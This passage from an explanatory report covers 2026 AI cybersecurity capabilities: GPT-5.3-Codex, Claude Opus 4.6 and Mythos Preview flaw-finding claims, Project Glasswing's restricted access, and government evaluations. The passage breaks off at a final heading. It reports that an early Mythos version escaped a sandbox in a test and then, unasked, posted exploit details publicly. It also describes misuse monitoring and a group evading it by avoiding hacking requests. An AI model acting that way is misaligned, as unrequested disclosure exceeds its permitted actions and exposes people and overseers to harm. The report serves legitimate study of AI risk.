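An outside security lab, Irregular, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex and was less impressed. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. It made partial progress in many of them, but lost track of what it was doing between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular found it "materially similar" to the two previous models, though the comparison isn't exact because Irregular ran those models with different software. OpenAI included the unfavourable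 result in its system card.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out the uncertainty when he wrote that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Treating a borderline model as High is sensible, because a lab that waits for proof will sometimes release a dangerous model without enough protection. But outsiders then cannot read the label as a measurement of the model's abilities.

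OpenAI thought some details of its safeguards could help attackers, so it put them in an internal report instead of publishing them. Automated monitors rerouted high-risk requests from the model to the weaker GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, but verified defenders could keep using the stronger model through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Later in 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical", the level above High.

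### Five hundred flaws from Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic told Axios that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software (*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). Anthropic claimed results on software in real use, whereas OpenAI had reported scores on exercises. The Hacker News (2026) named three of the affected programs: Ghostscript, which processes documents for printing; OpenSC, which handles smart cards; and CGIF, which creates GIF images.

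Anthropic's researchers put the model in a virtual machine with the latest versions of several open-source projects and standard tools, including fuzzers, according to SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026). They gave it no special instructions or custom software. They had it look for memory corruption, the kind of flaw in the photo library example, partly because a program that corrupts its memory often crashes, which makes such flaws relatively easy to confirm.

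Blueinfy's *Offensive AI Is Here* (2026) summarises how human security researchers validated the findings and Anthropic coordinated patches with the maintainers. Anthropic also introduced probes that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber misuse while it works. It acknowledged that 90-day disclosure deadlines might not last now that models find flaws this quickly.

Anthropic described only three of the 500 flaws in detail. It had good reason to withhold details of the unpatched ones, but readers could not check the total or the severity ratings. A reader commenting on Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) called the coverage "breathless speculation" and could not tell from the published snippet whether the OpenSC flaw was exploitable. The objection about OpenSC is fair, since a real flaw is not always exploitable.

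Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, defended the claim in a post that Willison (2026) republished. He argued that finding vulnerabilities may suit language models better than any other software task, because the flaws follow patterns, there are many public examples to learn from, and a model can test each guess by running the program. He also thought that labs with so much money had no need to fake results they could pay for. His technical argument is stronger, since a rich company can still exaggerate.

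Unlike the espionage report, the bug-finding claim became easier to check over time, because maintainers eventually publish their fixes. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla, which makes the browser, had rated 14 of them high-severity. This was an early test of the claim in which the software's maker had judged the findings, though it covered only a small number of flaws.

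Anthropic also asked the model to write exploits for the Firefox flaws. The model succeeded in only a few cases, and Anthropic called the exploits crude. They worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised part of the browser can do. In early 2026, then, Anthropic's public model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an advantage if they could patch quickly enough.

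### Share prices and the Mythos leak

On 20 February Anthropic turned the bug-finding work into a product, Claude Code Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Shares in security companies fell the same day. Bloomberg reported drops of about 8% for CrowdStrike and Cloudflare and more than 9% for Okta and SailPoint, while a broad cybersecurity fund lost 4.9%.

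Leavitt, in *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Security*, attributed the fall to investors' fear that AI agents would make existing security products less valuable. If so, they were worried about competition rather than attacks. But they reacted indiscriminately, because a tool that finds mistakes in source code does not replace the services of CrowdStrike, which mainly watches running computers for intruders, or of Okta and SailPoint, which manage who can log in to what.

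Fortune reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The files included a draft announcement describing a model called Claude Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", with a warning that coming models would exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing system, and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. Cybersecurity shares fell again on 27 March, with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each losing roughly 6%.

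The leak accidentally disclosed the model's capabilities without a system card, test results or an example of a flaw, so investors were reacting to a sentence in a draft announcement. Anthropic published its evidence in April, when it announced Mythos Preview.

Such falls in security companies' shares do not reliably show how dangerous investors think a model is. More dangerous attacks could push the shares up by increasing spending on security, or down if investors expected existing products to fail. Fear of competition could cause the same fall. One day's price also reflects other events that day, including moves in the wider market and in software shares, which had been falling for weeks over worries about AI. To isolate the effect of an announcement, an analyst would at least have to subtract those moves and see whether the remaining loss lasted. Even then, the result would measure what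 investors expected security companies to earn, and those investors had no more access to Mythos than anyone else.

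## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the organisations that would get it, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It also published the evidence missing from its leaked draft. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the release decision.

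Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic had not trained it specifically to break into software. Carlini and colleagues attributed its hacking skills to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. If they were right, any lab whose models kept getting better at programming would eventually have one with similar hacking skills.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. They first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, a precaution Anthropic had not taken with any earlier model.

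### How the model searched for flaws

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, a closed-off environment with no internet connection, and ran Mythos Preview in it through Claude Code. They gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw and ran the program to check for it. It repeated this until it either stopped without a finding or wrote a bug report with a proof of concept.

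Mythos Preview first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, and a file that processed data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then ran many copies of the model at once and started each on a different file, so that they would not all find the same flaw. Finally, another copy read each report and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

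A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the $20,000 total is a better measure of what it cost to find the flaw. Neither figure seems to include the time of the people who checked the results.

As with Opus 4.6, the researchers concentrated on memory corruption because it is easy to confirm. All 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had reported were real. Mythos Preview also reported many logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, but the researchers could not confirm those as reliably.

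### The flaws Anthropic showed

Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could describe only a few. These were the main examples:

| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Working exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine over the internet | The flaw only allows a crash |
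| FFmpeg, which processes video | 16 years | Crash the program with a malicious video | No, and Anthropic thought one would be hard to build |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take complete control of a file server without logging in | Yes, built without human help |
| Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | Several flaws of different ages | Turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine | Yes, by combining flaws |

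Outsiders could check the OpenBSD example. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the programmer Willison (2026) found the patch, which OpenBSD had published on 25 March as a "reliability fix", and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. The flaw combined a missing check, harmless by itself, with a second mistake that normal traffic could never trigger. An attacker could use it to crash machines repeatedly, which might take down a company's network, but not to steal data.

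The FFmpeg flaw was less serious than its age suggests, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that it was not of critical severity. Anthropic emphasised in its announcement that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, but the line failed only on a kind of video that no ordinary software produces and that random testing was unlikely to create. The discovery is better evidence of how carefully the model reads code than of the danger the model poses.

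The FreeBSD flaw is better evidence of danger. After several hours of scanning, Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit that let anyone on the internet take control of a vulnerable server, without human help after the first request. But the exploit was fairly simple, because several standard protections happened not to cover that part of FreeBSD. A security company had also shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so Mythos Preview's advance in this case was doing it without guidance.

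The researchers had nearly a dozen examples in which the model combined two, three or four Linux flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account. The model also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans, because the Linux kernel has several layers of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that block an attack to remain useful, but they expect those that only make an attack tedious to become much weaker, since a model can do tedious work quickly.

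Anthropic's broadest claim was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Outsiders could not check the browser claim in April because the browser makers had not yet patched the flaws. The model found the flaws and built the first stage of the exploits alone, but researchers then worked with it to make some of the attacks more severe. One result was a web page that could give an attacker control of a visitor's operating system.

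### The Firefox comparison

Anthropic measured the improvement over Opus 4.6 by repeating its earlier experiment with Firefox. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control of the program in another 29 attempts.

According to Anthropic's system card, the model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. It made five attempts starting from each category, 250 in all. To succeed, it had to use a flaw to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which the browser's JavaScript engine should never allow.

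In this test, the model did not have to find the flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox 148. As in the experiment with Opus 4.6, the test environment also lacked the browser's sandbox and other protections. The result therefore does not show that Mythos Preview could take over a Firefox user's computer.

Almost all of the 181 successes also relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic ran the test again without those two, and Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and did so unreliably. That gap is smaller than 181 successes against 2, but Mythos Preview was clearly much better at recognising which crashes were useful and turning them into exploits.

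In a broader test on current software, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once, but no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Ten successes in about 7,000 attempts still matter, because an attacker needs only one flaw in a widely used program.

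Outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, also saw an improvement (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). According to the system card, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had no active defences. The model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox.

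Anthropic also disclosed that an earlier version of the model had behaved recklessly. During a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. The model had not gained access to its own parameters or to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic said that later training had made such behaviour rarer.

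### From 198 reviewed reports to "thousands"

Anthropic's announcement stated without qualification that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain that all the flaws were of high or critical severity, because people had checked only a small sample of the reports.

The model rated the severity of each flaw it reported, and security contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. Their rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if the remaining reports were equally accurate, the model would have found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

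Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the contractors first, so their verdicts on these 198 reports may not apply to the rest. If Anthropic had chosen the 198 at random, the rate of exact agreement for all the reports would probably lie between 84% and 93%.

The percentages measure agreement about severity. Carlini and colleagues did not report how many findings the contractors rejected as false or already known, or whether the contractors saw the model's ratings, which could have influenced them, before giving their own. They also did not report how often the contractors rated a flaw as less serious than the model did, although when the model had put a flaw in the top category, any contractor who disagreed must have rated it lower.

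These gaps make the exact total uncertain, but it would be small only if the error rate were very high. Even if half of the severe findings were wrong or overrated, more than a thousand would remain. "Thousands" was therefore a plausible estimate in April, and Anthropic should have presented it as an estimate in the announcement too.

Anthropic published 15 hashes of reports and exploits for some of the flaws it could not describe, which affected web browsers, the Linux kernel, smartphones, cryptography software and other targets. It later used the same kind of hash in its public ledger. Anthropic promised to publish each document once the flaw had been through its disclosure process, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

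Anthropic put these hashes in a public post, so anyone who saved the page can later show that the company already had the documents in April. But the files could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, and readers could not judge the documents until they were released. The 15 hashes also covered only the flaws mentioned in the post, which were presumably among the most impressive, so they could never confirm the figure of thousands.

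### Who received the model

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead it created Project Glasswing, a trusted-access programme for organisations that build or maintain important software. The eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

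Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for participants to use Mythos Preview. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

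The credits were worth 25 times as much as the donations, although they probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. The credits covered use of the model, mainly to find flaws, while the donations were meant to help open-source maintainers respond. Many maintainers were already struggling with the number of reports. Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, as saying he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports, many of them very good.

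Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for three kinds of possible misuse: work that is almost never legitimate, such as building a computer worm; work that is sometimes legitimate but could do great harm, such as developing exploits; and routine work that could still be harmful, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It did not block any of them, because defenders might need all but the first. For a public release, it planned to always block the first kind and usually block the second. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

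Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. The most prominent restriction of an AI model on cybersecurity grounds was therefore its developer's voluntary decision.

### Why publicise a model and withhold it?

Anthropic argued for withholding the model because the same skills help attackers and defenders, but not necessarily at the same time. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with fuzzers, which did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but which defenders now rely on. The researchers expected language models to eventually help defenders more too, but thought attackers might gain more in the short term if labs released such models carelessly.

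Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits than its ability to find flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that the ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. They were most concerned that the model could combine several partial attacks into a complete one. Opus 4.6, which could find serious flaws but rarely exploit them, remained on sale.

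Anthropic publicised the model's abilities because it wanted the whole software industry to prepare. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some might release them without precautions. Carlini and colleagues advised organisations outside Project Glasswing to start searching their code with models that were already public, to install updates faster, and to plan for serious flaws in old software that nobody supports any more. To make that advice convincing, Anthropic had to explain why it had become urgent. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what the project had learned.

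The announcement was also good advertising. In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the education company DeepLearning.AI compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and saw "elements of a publicity stunt", but acknowledged that the caution might be justified. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release creates excitement, but thought the restriction was reasonable. He was persuaded partly by maintainers such as Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel, who said that AI-generated reports had been obvious rubbish until recently but now described real flaws.

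Anthropic also gave a political reason, writing that abilities like these made it more important for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. It said it had been discussing the model with American officials. Anthropic sells advanced AI and benefits from that argument, so readers had reason to weigh it separately from the technical results.

### Unauthorised access

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. The forum was a Discord channel for people who collect information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked not to be named. It also received screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users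 gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The group that accessed Claude Mythos without authorization needed little technical skill. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits and information stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

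Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the launch.

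The group reportedly avoided using the model for hacking so that Anthropic would not notice them. This was sensible because Anthropic's monitoring looked for dangerous requests, and harmless ones would rarely set it off. To catch a group like this, a company has to check who is using the model as well as what they ask for.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Such wide access is a weakness of the design, but the group got in through a contractor that tested models for Anthropic, and a shorter list of partners would not have stopped them. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. He offered no evidence, though a government has more ways to recruit a contractor than a group of hobbyists does.

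Publicity may have made the problem worse. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had been "effectively a challenge" to get hold of Mythos. The group that got in collected unreleased models as a hobby, so it had other reasons to try, but it gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

The episode weakened the argument for restricted release but did not refute it. Defenders have a head start only if everyone who handles the model keeps it secure, including contractors not involved in the defensive work. But the reports describe people using the model, not copying its parameters, so Anthropic could still cut them off. A few people with access for two weeks also pose a much smaller risk than a release to everyone. The political damage may have been greater. As The Next Web pointed out, Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense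 for labelling it a supply-chain risk, and part of its case was that it carefully controlled access to its models.

### From 50 organisations to 200

On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the roughly 50 that already had access. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had hardly covered, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic described as high or critical in severity.

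Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not examine the selection or see which industries and countries were still missing.

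Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools in the meantime. Project Glasswing had 200 members. Adding more of them one group at a time could protect some of the most widely used software, but it could not reach everyone else before other companies had comparable models.

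A general release would reach them, but it required safeguards that could stop criminals without blocking defenders. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. It had sounded more confident five days earlier, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) quoted it as having made "swift progress" on safeguards that would let it offer models of this level to all customers. Both statements could be true if Anthropic expected to finish the safeguards within weeks, but that schedule left little time for anyone outside the company to test them.

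Project Glasswing ran as a separate programme for six months. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access, which security teams could apply for based on the work they did. It moved Glasswing's members into the level called Specialized Access.

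## Supporters, sceptics and independent tests of Mythos Preview

People debating Mythos Preview often treated an answer to one of three questions as an answer to all of them: whether the model could do what Anthropic claimed, whether other models could do the same, and whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Critics who showed that a cheap model could recognise one of the publicised flaws had evidence about that model's abilities, but they had not tested Mythos Preview, which few of them could use.

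### Tests by the British and American governments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to Mythos Preview. It first tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises, where it succeeded in 73% of its expert-level attempts. No model had completed an exercise at that level before April 2025.

Those exercises test one skill at a time. To test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first survey to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected that the model would have got further with a higher limit.

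The simulation was easier than a real intrusion. The model started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. The network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Small firms with no security staff may have networks similar to the simulated one.

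AISI tested an early version of the model and later received a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version doubled the success rate on The Last Ones to 6 in 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts. The early version had never finished Cooling Tower, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, not the industrial equipment.

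AISI also estimates the longest task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long an expert would take. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI could not tell by how much because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also could not tell whether the results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

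The American results came in July, when CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used Mythos Preview as a comparison for a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI ran two cyber tests. The first, CTF-Archive, is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises. The second, ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, covers 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 possible achievements it reaches, from running the faulty code and triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes.

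| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at turning a known flaw into an exploit, with a lead on ExploitBench of about ten times the statistical uncertainty. It was not clearly better at hacking puzzles in general, since GPT-5.5 led on CTF-Archive, though by a margin small enough to be chance.

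An earlier run of ExploitBench also put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5, but by a wider margin. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that Mythos Preview, with occasional hints, averaged 9.90 of the 16 achievements and gained full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and gained full code execution on two. Those averages are about 62% and 34% of the achievements, a gap of 28 percentage points, compared with 16.5 in CAISI's test. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and ExploitBench's developers verified the transcripts. CAISI wrote its own version of the test and switched off the outer safeguards on both companies' models, so it isn't possible to say which change narrowed the gap.

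### Finding flaws in real software

Neither agency measured how well Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws in widely used software, the ability Anthropic had publicised most. The evidence on that comes mainly from people who tried the model on their own code, and it is mixed.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had expected a long list of findings, but his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reported only one ("yes, as in singular one"). The flaw was of low severity, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted four false alarms from the same scan. Stenberg had not run the scan himself. According to an extract on Bubbles, a site that collects links, he had signed a contract for access and waited weeks before receiving an offer to have someone else run it. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was more advanced at finding flaws than earlier tools.

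But curl was an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in it, and Stenberg conceded that those might have been easier to find. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission), adds that curl does far less than a browser or an operating system and so gives attackers fewer openings. The essay contrasts curl with Firefox, whose developers credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the 423 security bugs they fixed in April. Neither case shows how much better the model was than its predecessors, because nobody had given an older model the same version of the code and budget.

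Security companies had mixed results too. XBOW, a startup that sells automated penetration testing, found Mythos Preview "extremely powerful for source code audits" but weaker at confirming that an exploit worked, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). XBOW also thought the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. The companies Axios covered got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. When XBOW tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on websites with only the source code to work from, Mythos Preview did much better, but XBOW considered the cheaper GPT-5.5 a better choice for most purposes.

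Mythos Preview did much worse in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested for one kind of web flaw, in which changing an identifier in a request reveals somebody else's data. Mythos Preview ranked 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. The comparison was uneven because Semgrep ran Mythos through an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and graded its answers by a different method. The result still suggests that a model can be excellent at finding memory-corruption flaws but mediocre at finding another common type.

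The research group Epoch AI tried to reconcile the evidence. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's credits had encouraged more searching, which might have produced a similar rise with older models.

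Epoch thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. This is partly because a model that can build an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. If so, the advance in exploit-building also helped defenders by reducing the human checking that Anthropic had called the bottleneck.

### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

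Within two days of the announcement, AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, published the challenge that sceptics cited most. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described how the company gave eight models only the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, told them which value an attacker could control, and asked them to assess the function. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters that cost a small fraction of Mythos Preview's price.

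The models' results differed on the OpenBSD flaw. One of the eight, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole chain of mistakes. Kimi K2 identified part of it, and Qwen3 32B's output described the code as robust. The prompt also included an instruction to consider what happens when the program's sequence numbers wrap around, which is close to the central problem in the flaw.

Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in an operating system. Whoever searches the whole system has to decide where to look, may need to connect code in several files, and doesn't know whether there is anything to find. False alarms also matter far more in a full search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them seriously flawed, and a model always recognises the flaw but wrongly flags one safe function in ten. The model scores 100% if it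 is shown only the flawed function, but produces about 1,000 false reports along with the true one if it is shown the whole program.

AISLE's models did report flaws in safe code. After a reader, Chase Brower, noticed that one of them still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, Fort tested the repaired function on seven models, most of them three times. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised it as safe in every run. Three models called it vulnerable all three times, often with the same wrong argument about negative numbers. Fort acknowledged that a tool like that would overwhelm maintainers with false reports.

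He replied that the software around the model should narrow the search and check the results, as it had in Anthropic's set-up. With a cheap model, a company can afford to examine everything. AISLE had been working this way since mid-2025, using models from several companies, and counted more than 180 externally confirmed CVEs. According to the penetration tester's essay, AISLE rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw in a later experiment with models as small as GPT-5.4 nano, but did not claim to have done the same for OpenBSD. AISLE also pointed out that it and Anthropic each had three published flaws in the same FreeBSD release cycle. That is better evidence than the original test, because AISLE had to find its three without knowing where they were, although a count of flaws doesn't show how serious they were or how much they cost to find.

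Two other companies tried to reproduce the discoveries from a less convenient starting point. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security had the model divide the file into chunks, and a separate copy then examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the code.

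| Test | What each model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | One function, with context or a hint | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 |
| Semgrep | One whole file, 8 attempts | Fully explained by none of 5 models | Fully explained by none of 5 |
| Vidoc Security | One file, divided into chunks, 3 attempts | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in every attempt | Opus 4.6 in every attempt, GPT-5.4 in none |

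Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's attempts. Both used the same model, so the difference came from the method, as Fort would have predicted. Opus 4.6 also did much better when Semgrep narrowed its test to the function containing the flaw.

Semgrep's eight attempts are few compared with the thousand runs Anthropic made on OpenBSD, so a model that failed all eight might still have succeeded in a thousand. Vidoc chose files it knew contained a flaw, and did not report how many false alarms the other chunks produced. It had only partial success with the FFmpeg flaw and with one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell security software, and each concluded that customers need good software around the model.

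Together, the experiments show that models on sale before April could find at least some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, if someone built a suitable system around them and pointed it at the right file. No one has tested whether they could have found as many across whole codebases for the same money.

None of the three companies tried to build the exploits, but Fort did ask models how they would attack FreeBSD under a constraint that Mythos Preview had faced. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw let an attacker send only 304 per request. Mythos Preview had spread its attack over 15 requests. No other model proposed this, though several suggested plausible alternatives, which AISLE did not run. Fort accepted that Mythos Preview might outdo other models at this kind of invention.

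### GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos Preview

GPT-5.5 gave sceptics a simpler argument, because OpenAI had released it to the public. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) cited AISI's finding that the two models were comparable. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as did Mythos Preview in AISI's first test.

That first test used the early version. Epoch explained that Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version, which later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Many older benchmarks could not show the difference between the two models because both scored near the maximum, but Mythos Preview was well ahead on newer, harder tests of exploit-building. Schneier's title also went further than the evidence, because breaking into a simulated network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in software.

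*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that by July, four publicly released closed models had also completed The Last Ones, the network simulation. Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become open-weight, completed it once in ten attempts. But Kimi K3 gained full code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Other developers were therefore catching up quickly with Mythos Preview's unusual ability to attack simulated networks, and more slowly with its ability to exploit software flaws.

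### Was Anthropic right to withhold the model?

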